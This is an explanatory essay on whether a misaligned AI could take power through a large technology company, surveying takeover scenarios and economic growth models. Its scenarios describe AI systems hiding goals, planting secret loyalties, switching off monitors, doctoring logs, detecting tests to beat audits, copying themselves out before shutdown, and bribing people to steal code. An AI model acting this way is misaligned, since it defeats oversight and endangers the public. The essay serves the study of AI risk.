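# Dominant technology companies as a base for a misaligned AI

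## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A few technology companies run systems that other organizations depend on: the data centers that store their records, the accounts their staff log in with, the apps where their customers shop and talk, and in some cases the channels that move their money. These companies are giving a growing share of their own work to artificial intelligence (AI), and some are also frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. Researchers have long asked whether an AI system with goals nobody intended could take power from people. The narrower question here is whether it could do so from inside one company with customers worldwide, without first controlling a state.

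### Misaligned AI and disempowerment

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, similarly defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society. Misalignment can arise because developers shape a model's goals indirectly, by rewarding some outputs over others during training, and the reward may be a poor stand-in for what they want. The survey cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A model can also generalize wrongly from its training examples. Neither failure requires the AI to be conscious or hostile, a point central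 to the analysis in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026).

An unintended goal could be harmless. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) sets out a two-step argument that such a goal leads an AI to seek power. First, some AI systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal. Second, because some things, such as money, help with almost any goal, many of these systems will try to get them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) adds that people would use whatever power they have to switch off or correct a misaligned system, which gives the system an incentive to take that power from them. Bales doubts parts of the two-step argument and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

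Disempowerment here means that nearly all people and their institutions have lastingly lost the ability to decide what happens to them. People could be disempowered while staying alive and even prosperous. Bales separates three forms. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties. In disenfranchisement, humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilization. He concludes that the most radical forms would require AI systems to hold extremely strong power, and that the case for expecting them to hold that much is speculative.

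People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, an AI that wrecks the systems a city runs on has taken control away from its residents, even if it governs nobody. This matters here because a company can disrupt life on a large scale far more easily than it can govern. Sienicki and Sienicki count the loss as permanent disempowerment only once people have no realistic way to restore their influence. By that test, a week without banking would be a disaster but not permanent disempowerment.

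### Why an AI would need a base

An AI needs more than intelligence to affect the world. Sienicki and Sienicki write an AI system's effective power as a function of its cognitive capability, its autonomy, its access to resources, the authority people have delegated to it and its coordination with other actors, all within surrounding institutions and controls. Most of these factors lie outside the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki give the function no specific form and do not claim that every factor must be present, so it can serve as a checklist but not as a measure of power.

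Computing power comes first, since an AI runs on physical chips. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies of an AI could run on the machines used to train it. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy. On his assumptions, whoever trains the first AI able to do a remote worker's job could therefore use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. The figure depends on a rough estimate of the computation needed for training and assumes a date around 2036. Karnofsky acknowledges that dependence on servers is also a weakness. If most of them are in a few places, people who recognize the danger can attack them or shut them down. He therefore argues that hostile AIs would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could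 operate safely. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might keep using a company's own server farm while faking the signs of ordinary profitable work.

A server farm needs electricity, usually from a grid that somebody else can disconnect, and money for chips, power and wages. At least until robots can do the work, it also needs technicians to replace failed parts, electricians to maintain substations, and security guards. Finally, it needs a person or organization with the legal standing to sign contracts such as a lease. Software generally cannot own a building, open a bank account or sue a supplier who fails to deliver, but a company can. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a corporate form for AI agents, the "A-corp", and considers the objection that it would speed up humanity's disempowerment. It replies that the safeguards are political, since humans would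 still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. An AI that controlled an ordinary company could use that company's legal standing without any new corporate form.

The headquarters Karnofsky describes is mainly a place for a misaligned AI to hide. A large technology company would also offer the working access it already has to other people's systems.

### What these companies operate

A cloud provider rents out computing, storage and software that it runs in its own data centers. A hotel chain, for example, may own no servers and take all its bookings on rented ones. The provider manages these machines through a control plane, the software that creates, changes and shuts down customers' systems. When a ticket seller expects a rush at nine o'clock, its engineers can use the control plane to add two hundred servers and release them at noon. Whoever commands the control plane can also remove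 a customer's servers without being asked.

An identity system controls who can log in to which accounts and machines. An office worker uses one when she signs in once in the morning and can then open her email, the payroll and the shared files. If the system blocks her login, she loses access to all of them. An update channel is the route by which a company installs new software on devices it has already sold or licensed, as when a phone restarts overnight with a new version of its operating system. The owner has usually agreed to updates in advance and seldom inspects them.

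The public sees more of the remaining two, consumer platforms and payment networks. A consumer platform is a service where large numbers of people search, watch, talk or buy, and where the company's software chooses what each of them sees, such as which video plays next. A payment network carries messages between a buyer's bank and a seller's bank. When someone taps a card for a coffee, the network passes the request to the buyer's bank and returns an approval within seconds, and the card payment can't go through without it.

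Reach means the number and importance of the people, firms and governments whose systems a company can read, change or switch off. A company can have one of these abilities without the others. A payment network can refuse a purchase but cannot open the buyer's letters, and a cloud provider may be able to switch off a customer's machine but not read the encrypted files on it. Contracts alone do not determine reach, because a system may have technical access beyond what anyone authorized, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe.

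### A captured company, an ambitious executive, a captured government

A company is captured when a misaligned AI in effect makes its important decisions, whether or not the managers know it. The board may still meet and vote, but the AI supplies the forecasts the directors read, the options they choose between and the software that carries out their choice.

That case differs from one in which a company head uses an obedient AI to take power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organization Apollo Research, describes an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and begins to use it for personal ends. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could seize a country with AI, describes another tool, the secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition in an AI to serve one person or group against its stated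 purpose. A chief executive could order AI workers to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build it into their successors. Making AI more obedient to its operator would not prevent this, because the operator is the person trying to take power.

An AI might also capture a government. It would then command police, courts and an army, so it would no longer matter whether a company is a sufficient base. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that citizens could lose influence over their governments even if no AI seizes power. States have depended on citizens for labor, taxes and military service, which gave rulers a reason to respond to them. If AI takes over those functions, rulers will have less reason to do so.

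In practice the cases can overlap. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant asks how to classify a leader who believes he is in charge while AI systems that are almost sure to win keep him in place for convenience. Under the definition of a captured company, the test is whose will would prevail in a disagreement that mattered, so this leader's company is captured. The same discussion gives a reason to expect overlap. Someone attempting a coup must rely on AI and cannot easily ask other people to check it, since most of them would oppose the plan, and this would help a misaligned system. Evidence that developers fail to detect hidden loyalties is therefore relevant to both the executive and the AI, but evidence about executives' ambitions does not show what an AI would do.

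### Four conditions

For a company to be a sufficient base, the AI must control the company, the company must have worldwide reach, that reach must give the AI control beyond the company, and the arrangement must survive the response of governments.

Tests of AI systems, records of incidents and figures on delegated work are evidence about whether a misaligned AI could hold a company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) tracks how developers hand over doing research, reviewing it and finally making the decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People at Anthropic and other developers still set the broad direction and make the major decisions about whether to proceed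 or stop. Running a company also involves work beyond research, such as managing contracts, budgets and customers' systems.

Reaching the world is the easiest condition to observe, because market shares show how many customers depend on a company and outages show what stops working when its systems fail.

Whether a company can turn its reach into control is harder to establish. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that one actor can carry out its will despite resistance. An outage is weak evidence of power in this sense because no one wills it. Better evidence comes from cases in which a company deliberately cut off a customer and the customer either gave way or found a substitute, and from experiments on whether feeds and chatbots change what people believe. Economic models address another route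 to control, in which a company grows until it outproduces everyone else. At its extreme, this route leads to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition.

The evidence on survival includes companies that had armies, military attacks on data centers, and the legal record of governments giving firms orders, seizing them or breaking them up. Humans directed the company in each of these precedents, so applying them to an AI requires a further inference.

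Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway. As an illustration, if each of the four conditions had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be one in sixteen. The conditions are not independent, because an AI skilled enough to take over a large company unnoticed would probably also be good at exploiting the dependence of the company's customers.

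### Companies that outreach states, and states that license companies

Some scholars hold that a few companies already reach further than most states. Singh and Reuel summarize two of them. The political scientist Ian Bremmer treats the largest technology firms as a new kind of geopolitical actor, and Vili Lehdonvirta's book *Cloud Empires* describes them as ruling the internet like autocrats. A company can update its software in a hundred countries overnight, while a state's laws mostly apply only within its borders. Supporters of this view often compare a company's market value with a country's annual output, as Bollerman's master's thesis *Digital Sovereigns* (2024) does at length. The comparison is weak because the price of all a firm's shares and the goods a country produces in one year are different kinds of quantity. A better argument is that ministries, banks and hospitals that run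 on a company's machines depend on it too much to treat it as just another supplier.

But every company exists by permission of states. Its charter, property and contracts have force because courts uphold them. Police can enter its data centers and arrest its directors, with an army to back them up. Singh and Reuel list other levers, including antitrust cases, fines, export controls and restrictions on chips or grid power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ranks AI companies as a risk in their own right because of their data centers, their expertise and their daily contact with millions of users. But he places them below the Chinese Communist Party, AI-capable democracies and undemocratic countries with large data centers, because companies lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". Much of what they would need to do to rule would be illegal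 or look highly suspicious. His ranking concerns people who misuse AI, so it applies only partly to an AI acting for itself, which might hide its purposes better than an executive could. Governments may also have stronger AI of their own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that the most powerful systems will probably be built at the request of states seeking influence abroad.

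Permission restrains a company only if officials notice that something is wrong and can accept the consequences of withdrawing permission. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organization may keep both the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off and still hesitate because it has no workable alternative. Governments also have reasons to protect the firms they might need to restrain. Singh and Reuel describe states that subsidize their AI companies, shield them from antitrust action and buy surveillance and military tools from them. A government with these ties would protect a captured company, at least until it learned of the capture.

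## Scenarios in which an AI takes power through a company

No one has observed an AI taking over a large company or using one to disempower people, so the detailed accounts of how this might happen are fiction. They can't show that the outcome is likely, but they have to describe what the company does at each step from ordinary business to ruling the world. This lets readers see at which step the company's own resources are no longer enough. At that step, the scenarios below usually add secrecy, a government or a weapon.

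### The Omega Team

The fullest account of a rise to power through business is the physicist Max Tegmark's story of the Omega Team. It comes from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and the magazine Nautilus published it as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas are a small group inside a technology company. They have built an AI, Prometheus, that is mediocre at most things but good at programming AI systems, and one Friday morning they set it to improve itself. By nightfall it can earn money. The Omegas rent servers from Amazon's cloud and use them to do small paid tasks, such as transcribing recordings, on Amazon's online task marketplace under thousands of false names. Each dollar of server time earns more than two dollars, and they double their money every eight hours. They have to stop growing at about $1 million a day, because larger sums would draw attention.

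Of the products they could then sell, computer games would earn the most, but a game needs full access to the player's machine, and the Omegas fear that code written by Prometheus would use that access to escape. They choose films, which people can watch without running unknown software. Their new media company sells animated series at 49 cents an episode and takes in $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million after three. Shell companies build data centers whose staff believe they run an ordinary cloud business. Engineers at scattered sites work from research reports by Prometheus, thinking that colleagues elsewhere wrote them. Within two years the Omegas have the best computer hardware in the world, which they keep for Prometheus, while firms they secretly own sell new batteries, drugs and robots.

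The Omegas gain political power through news channels, which they open within a year of the launch. The channels are free, carry no advertising and lose money by design. They first earn trust by exposing local scandals. In divided countries the Omegas give each faction its own channel, apparently under a different owner, and where a government censors the press, the channels at first comply. After about two years the channels begin to persuade viewers, calming old conflicts and building support for seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to social services, cuts to military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Most of these policies shrink the state, and the last transfers its services to firms the Omegas own. Those firms also hire laid-off workers for community projects. Winning people's loyalty takes little money, because the poorest half of humanity had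 earned only about 4% of the world's income. Parties that adopt the slogans win landslides with candidates Prometheus picked, and a charity funded by the Omegas' companies, the Humanitarian Alliance, ends up with a larger budget than all governments combined.

Of these scenarios, this one comes closest to making a company a sufficient base. The Omegas need no army at first because they persuade voters to shrink existing armies. But they still depend on secrecy and force, which money alone does not supply. Their chief executive warns them at the outset that governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop them or steal their code, so the owners must stay hidden from tax offices, intelligence services and reporters for years. Force is needed against dictators who refuse to be bought, and Tegmark gives one sentence to the coups and mass uprisings that remove them. He doesn't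 work through the hardest case for the plan, which would be a nuclear-armed state with a censored press.

The Omegas are also people, and Prometheus stays locked in its server room. They avoid selling games and other software, and building robot factories under Prometheus's direct control, because they fear it would escape. An AI acting for itself would not have that fear. But it would lack the humans who buy the advertisements, recruit the staff and front the companies, jobs the Omegas do not trust Prometheus to do. It would have to hire or deceive people to do these jobs, or start from a company that already employs such people.

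### Hidden goals inside a leading developer

More recent scenarios start from such a company. In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), Alex Kastner follows the head of OpenBrain, a fictional frontier developer. Kastner assumes that developers can give their AIs the goals they intend; that checking which goals an AI has remains harder, so nobody catches a plot in progress; that one company and one country have a commanding lead; and that the chief executive wants power and takes the chance when it comes. He acknowledges a tension between the first two assumptions, since it is unclear how a developer could be sure it had instilled a goal it can't inspect.

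Members of the project guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%. Those guesses are conditional on the world avoiding an AI takeover, so they exclude the scenarios in this section. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50% likely would have to halve them to get the overall chance. The guesses also cover only a lone executive, and the project puts the chance higher if small groups are included.

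In the story, the chief executive has private access to a version of Agent-3, the company's current model, that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. In July 2027 he asks it whether it could plant secret loyalties in the company's AIs. The main obstacle is the company's automated monitors, which were built mostly to catch spies. In August, while Washington is discussing tighter oversight, he orders it to go ahead. He already holds most of the permissions he needs, and he gets the rest by telling a few compliant employees that he is confidentially investigating insider threats. With the monitors off, copies of Agent-3 retrain the company's models on doctored data. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow the company's published rules but works for him.

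The government then creates an oversight committee and strips the chief executive of his special access, but it acts too late. Agent-4 talks ambitious committee members out of seizing more control and builds a successor, Agent-5, with the same loyalty. In early 2028 OpenBrain still has American rivals. Kastner considers whether it might buy up the supply of chips or hack the other companies' models, but is unsure that hacking would work. In the main story, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to put the rivals' computing power at OpenBrain's disposal. Agent-5 then spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces, plants flaws in the code of autonomous weapons and tilts social media in the chief executive's favor. An ally wins the 2028 presidential election. The chief executive never needs the weapons, because he can rule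 through a president who has lost all real power. His influence abroad also comes largely through the American state, and China's diplomats negotiate with him before they meet the president.

Kastner remarks that this scenario would look basically the same from outside as one in which an AI exploits the chief executive and later turns on him. The chief executive can't inspect the AI's goals either, so he would be risking everything on a loyalty he can't confirm.

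The project's earlier scenario, AI 2027, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, involves the same company but no plot by the AI. By June 2027 OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its computing power. Managers are wary of the AI's advice on allocating resources and handling the government, but its short-term advice keeps working out and they come to rely on it. By September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are thinking about 50 times as fast as people do. The human staff can barely follow, and they now relate to the AIs much as a board of directors relates to its company. Agent-4 is misaligned because, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, its training also rewarded answers that only looked honest. By then OpenBrain is close to being a captured company, though its managers still give the orders.

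In the AI 2027 ending where the race to develop AI continues, Agent-4's successor pursues Agent-4's goals, and the American government and military adopt it. The United States and China, both heavily armed, reach a peace in 2029 that is really a bargain between their AIs. The robot economy expands until it needs the land people live on, and in 2030 the AI that came out of that bargain kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. Even the happier ending leaves a committee of company leaders and officials with power over humanity's future.

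*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) tells a similar story of an AI called U3 that automates its parent company's research. U3 pretends to be cooperative while secretly gaining control of the company's infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, people at the company largely ignore their doubts about it.

The hidden goal passes from Agent-4 to Agent-5 in the same way whether an executive planted it or it arose in training. But others had more chances to notice the planting, because the executive had to ask for permissions, switch off monitors and lie to his staff. A goal that arises in ordinary training requires none of this. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks a government could stop executives from planting loyalties considerably more easily than anyone could prevent misalignment. In both stories, the AI starts with control of the company, then gets weapons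 and access to officials because the American state adopts it.

### When police and armies depend on one company

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives a reason a state might do so even if it saw the danger. In Planned Obsolescence, she argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals who drive. Developers already rely on AI to find and patch software flaws as fast as other AI systems can discover them. Auditors may need it to spot automated fraud, and police may need it to counter drones that can hunt a person down anywhere. Eventually every military would rely on AI to defend against other militaries' AI.

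The leading companies are now only a few months apart in capability. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference, and then no other AI would be good enough to guard against the leader's. People might have to rely on the leader's own AI, such as Claude, to protect them from it. Law enforcement and the military would depend wholly on one supplier. Cotra writes that if that supplier's AI were loyal to the company or its head, it would be as if foreign double agents staffed the entire government. The company might also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military.

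Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. Companies would also have to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do otherwise. A third party would have to verify that companies meet both requirements.

She aims these remedies at companies and executives, and they would do less against a misaligned AI. Selling the best model to everyone ends the company's exclusive access, but it would also put a model with its own goals in every police force and ministry that buys it. Training a model to obey the law helps only if the training works, and misalignment is a failure of training. The internal controls would catch someone tampering with a model, but not a goal that developed in training without anyone intending it.

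In a related report, *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. They identify three ways in which advanced AI could remove this check on power. Leaders could replace people with AI systems openly loyal to them. They could build secret loyalties into systems that others use. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the AI that is best at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

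Much of this argument also applies if a misaligned AI takes the place of the ambitious leader. Soldiers who might have refused its orders are gone, its hidden goal can pass from one generation of models to the next, and it has access to its own abilities before any auditor does. Many of the same precautions apply too, including audits for hidden objectives, records of how AI is used inside the company, and security measures that cover even senior executives. One difference is that a misaligned AI has to hide or work through a person, because nobody would knowingly deploy a robot army that obeys itself, while a president might openly push through one loyal to him. The report also considers the possibility that someone stages a coup with an AI that only pretends to be loyal, and succeeds until the AI takes power for itself.

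The report describes four routes to a coup with military AI. Three require the state to have already deployed such systems, but in the fourth, a company builds its own. AI automates the company's research and then its physical work, and the company raises trillions of dollars and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly despite its economic dominance, the chief executive has the robots make swarms of tiny drones, uses them to attack key officials, and declares himself head of state.

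### Robot companies at war with their governments

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which the government fights back. The paper presents its stories as possibilities to avoid rather than forecasts. In this scenario, private robot fleets can mine and manufacture everything needed to build more robots by 2029, so the companies that own them no longer depend on outside suppliers or even customers. Governments feel threatened but can't agree on laws, because one party has sided with the companies and the other with the established arms industry. Many employees come to trust their employer's protection more than their country's, and the rest quit.

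Open conflict begins by accident when spy drones from an authoritarian country enter one company's site. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks drone facilities in the country that sent them. When its own government sends in the police, frightened executives launch a covert cyberattack on that government, hoping to distract it and turn its anger on the foreign enemy. Investigators trace the attack to the company, and the government sends in the army. Robotics companies around the world, terrified by the precedent, take up arms against their own governments. One of them has secretly developed a pathogen and a vaccine for its staff. After the next government assault, it releases the pathogen, intending to bargain with the vaccine, but the bargaining fails and most people die.

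These companies have the factories, energy, robots and loyal workforce that a misaligned AI could want from a base. They still can't safely defy a state, because their robots do not deter the army and releasing the pathogen would cause a catastrophe without giving them control. People make all the decisions in the story, so it is little evidence of what an AI would do in their position. However, an AI that did not need living customers or employees would have less reason to hold the pathogen back.

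Critch and Tsimerman also describe an AI that acts for itself. In their story, the law forbids the most general AI systems from affecting people who haven't consented, so companies house them in closed facilities, where they run businesses through human staff. The employees carry out the AI's instructions, knowing that robots could do the work if it were legal. These companies outperform those with human leaders, and people let them make ever wider decisions. The takeover, however, begins at a social media company whose AI writes posts and videos to entertain its users. The AI persuades a robotics firm to supply drones and humanoid robots for a publicity stunt. Later it realizes that people could switch it off, and it sends a robot with a bag of cash to bribe and frighten an employee of another company into stealing the code of a more general system. The two AIs seize the internet and many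 of the world's robots, then announce what they have done. A minority of humanity sides with them, but they still have to win a global war. The AI's position at the social media company gave it money, contacts and a plausible reason to ask for robots, but having an audience did not give it power over governments.

### Losing control without a seizure

In all these scenarios, somebody takes power at an identifiable moment. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, makes an argument about states that needs no such moment and extends it to companies and the economy. Firms that let AI choose their investments, suppliers and staff would decide faster and better, and firms that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind, perhaps until they could no longer compete. An AI can be copied for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, so investors would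 favor businesses that use fewer people. People would expect this and put less effort into learning skills that AI will soon have, which would make firms even more dependent on AI.

Today the economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. Pay for work makes up about 60% of American output and consumer spending about 70%. As wages shrink, a smaller share of production is aimed at what people want to buy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but steer less and less of the economy, from a severe one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

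Companies can use their money to influence the governments and public opinion that might otherwise correct the economy. The tobacco industry did this for decades, shaping law and public attitudes. Companies profiting from AI would have the same incentive and far more money. Correcting the economy can also shift the problem to government. If the state supports everyone from taxes on AI companies, citizens come to depend on a government that already has less reason to respond to them.

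Since whole economies drift this way together, the argument gives no reason to think that one company is enough. It is still relevant because, if most large firms have handed their main decisions to AI, a captured company would no longer stand out, and its managers would have no human-run competitor to compare it with. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, which would help show how close an industry is to that point.

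### Where the companies' own power runs out

Large technology companies play a smaller part in these scenarios than one might expect. The Omegas are customers of a cloud provider. No one in any of the stories wins by threatening to cut a country off from its servers, logins or payments. The kind of existing reach used most is influence over what people watch and read, through the Omegas' news channels or the social media that Agent-5 slants. Otherwise the power comes from an AI much more capable than its opponents, and the company supplies the chips, the money and somewhere to work unobserved. The scenarios therefore explore how an AI might gain control of a company in much more detail than how today's corporate reach would help it.

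Each writer also has to explain why nobody takes the company's property away. In a discussion of one AI Futures Project scenario, a reader asked how control of resources passes from companies, which grow on investment and public support, to the AIs. Another replied that it happens once the AI controls enough military power to stop others from taking the resources. The Omegas delay the need for such power by hiding who owns what, and OpenBrain avoids a confrontation by making itself indispensable to the government. Only two of the stories have a company openly fight its own government with weapons it made, and they end in opposite ways. The executive with the tiny drones wins because he strikes the officials before they can respond, while the robotics companies fight armies that are ready for them and lose almost everything. The difference is a large technical lead, used by surprise, and the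 size of the business matters mainly as a way to get that lead. Whether growth alone could provide it is a question for economic models.

### Rival companies as a check

Most of these scenarios give one company a clear lead over its competitors. Prometheus has no competitor. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power, and its trailing competitors push for rules to slow it down only after OpenBrain has won over the president. The AI Futures Project says a single group would find it harder to act against government and society if several developers stayed at a similar level.

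*AI-enabled coups* gives three reasons to expect a single leader: fewer and fewer organizations can pay the rising cost of training, automated research would give the first company to achieve it a head start, and a government might merge its developers for the sake of security. But Cotra describes the leading companies as currently close to each other. If that lasts, rivals could provide checks that human regulators can't. Their AIs could examine a competitor's model for hidden goals with skills close to its own, and in sensitive settings such as an army, systems from different developers could watch each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, supports the same policy on a larger scale, with data centers and chip production spread across democratic countries and access to frontier AI open to many parties.

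Kastner's story includes such an examination, and it fails. The rival chief executives distrust OpenBrain's head and get permission to have their own AIs audit Agent-5. But OpenBrain is three to six months ahead, and Agent-5 knows when it is being tested, can make its internal workings unreadable to weaker systems, and can hack the testing equipment. The audit finds nothing wrong. The rivals don't believe the results, and officials attribute their complaints to envy.

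*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a scenario the project published in 2026, describes a closer race. Two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's Agent-4 is again misaligned and expects its makers to find out, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy allies with the leading Chinese AI, which is also misaligned. In October someone at OpenBrain leaks a memo about Agent-4 to the press. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge, and the president orders OpenBrain's AI and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, to test each other.

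The two systems run hundreds of tests over a week, including some that no human team could have designed. Elara-3 becomes confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. It can't prove this to the human scientists, because Agent-4 has doctored its own logs and draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's record. The experts call the evidence ambiguous. But the White House refuses to keep running a system that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" and orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The White House then uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, the opposite direction from Kastner's story.

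The rival's AI thus raises enough doubt for the government to act, and Agent-4 loses the company that was its base. But before the Chinese developer freezes its copies, Agent-4 sends itself to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers around the world, and it starts to weigh a takeover against a deal with humanity. Readers discussing the ending describe a treaty under which a new ruling AI limits Agent-4 to a quarter of the resources of space and its Chinese partner to half. Humanity would survive with the remaining quarter.

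The better result came partly from rivalry, but the scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent than in AI 2027. The shutdown depended on a leak and on a president willing to act on uncertain evidence during a race with China. With officials like those in Kastner's story, the same test results might have had no effect.

Rival AIs might also cooperate against people. Planned Obsolescence raises the possibility that misaligned AIs running the American and Chinese militaries would work together to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so a flaw in one company's AI may well appear in its competitors' AIs too, and an audit by a system with the same flaw would offer little protection.

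Competition also creates risks. Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves developers less time to make their systems safe, and that nobody knows how to keep several companies evenly matched. In the 2026 scenario, NeuroMorph rushes out a model that removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. The company raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 4% to 9% only after the deaths. Elaris stays longer with a design whose reasoning people can read, but it falls behind as a result and eventually abandons the design.

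A government can also easily remove the check. In both scenarios, the US government responds to the race with China by concentrating the country's computing power in one developer. It picks the company with the compromised AI in one scenario and the company whose AI looked more trustworthy in the other. Either way, no independent American system of similar strength is left to test the chosen company's next model.

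## Economic models: could one company outgrow the rest of the world?

In most of the scenarios, the winner uses a technical lead in secret or by surprise. A company with the best AI might instead come to produce more than everyone else combined, without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he calls speculative. The essay is mostly about countries, but in an appendix on companies he concludes that a single firm could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world, though it probably would not.

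### Growth that speeds up

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so if two economies grow at the same rate, the larger one stays larger by the same factor. In superexponential growth, the growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before and the ratio between the two economies increases. Davidson gives an example in which one country's output is 50% larger than another's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3% a year. If both countries follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the leader is still 14 years ahead, but those years now contain seven doublings, so its output is 128 times the follower's.

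Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, might accelerate economic growth. Today a factory owner who wants to expand needs more workers but can't manufacture them. With AGI and robots, an economy could turn its output into more labor, which would produce more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

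*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) examines how far such feedback can go when AI improves AI. A common model is dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the AI's capability and k is a constant. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date, so the model must stop being accurate before then. Ord shows that growth can head toward such a date only if the time each round of feedback takes shrinks toward zero. This limit matters even more for factories than for software, because each round of factory growth includes constructing buildings.

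### From $1 trillion to $400 trillion

In Davidson's scenario, a company first gets a monopoly on frontier AI. It gains a burst of progress by automating its own research before anyone else, and then it has to protect its lead. It might buy most of the world's AI chips, because its better products attract more investment or because its software gets more out of each chip. It might also lobby for favorable rules or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. By then AI would do far more of the world's thinking than people do, so the monopolist would control nearly all cognitive labor, adjusted for quality.

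Since thinking alone does not produce most goods, the company must then acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and infrastructure, before another developer catches up. Davidson estimates that the rest of the world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy, so the company would need machines that build more machines.

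In Davidson's example, the company has $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before its monopoly ends. To reach $400 trillion in that time, its capital would have to double about 8.6 times, or roughly once a month. Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI arrives. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. The table shows how the outcome depends on the doubling time, assuming it stays constant.

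| Time per doubling | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

The example holds the rest of the world's capital fixed. Ordinary growth of a few percent a year would hardly change the result over nine months. But the company's share would stop rising if everyone else's capital began to double as quickly as its own.

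The starting sum is also large. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, the most of any company, according to Fortune (October 2026), in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...". At that rate, spending $1 trillion would take about four and a half years. Fortune reports up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, so even the four together would not spend $1 trillion in a year. Much of this money pays for data centers, which can't build more data centers by themselves. But the budgets are growing fast. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), in "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...".

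### Davidson's revision and his critics

In a later note, Davidson wrote that he had been wrong to use the speed at which factories could multiply just after AGI arrives. He now thinks he should have used the speed at the end of a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI software so quickly that years of progress take months. By then the company would have much more capable AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots, so he considers the outcome more plausible than before.

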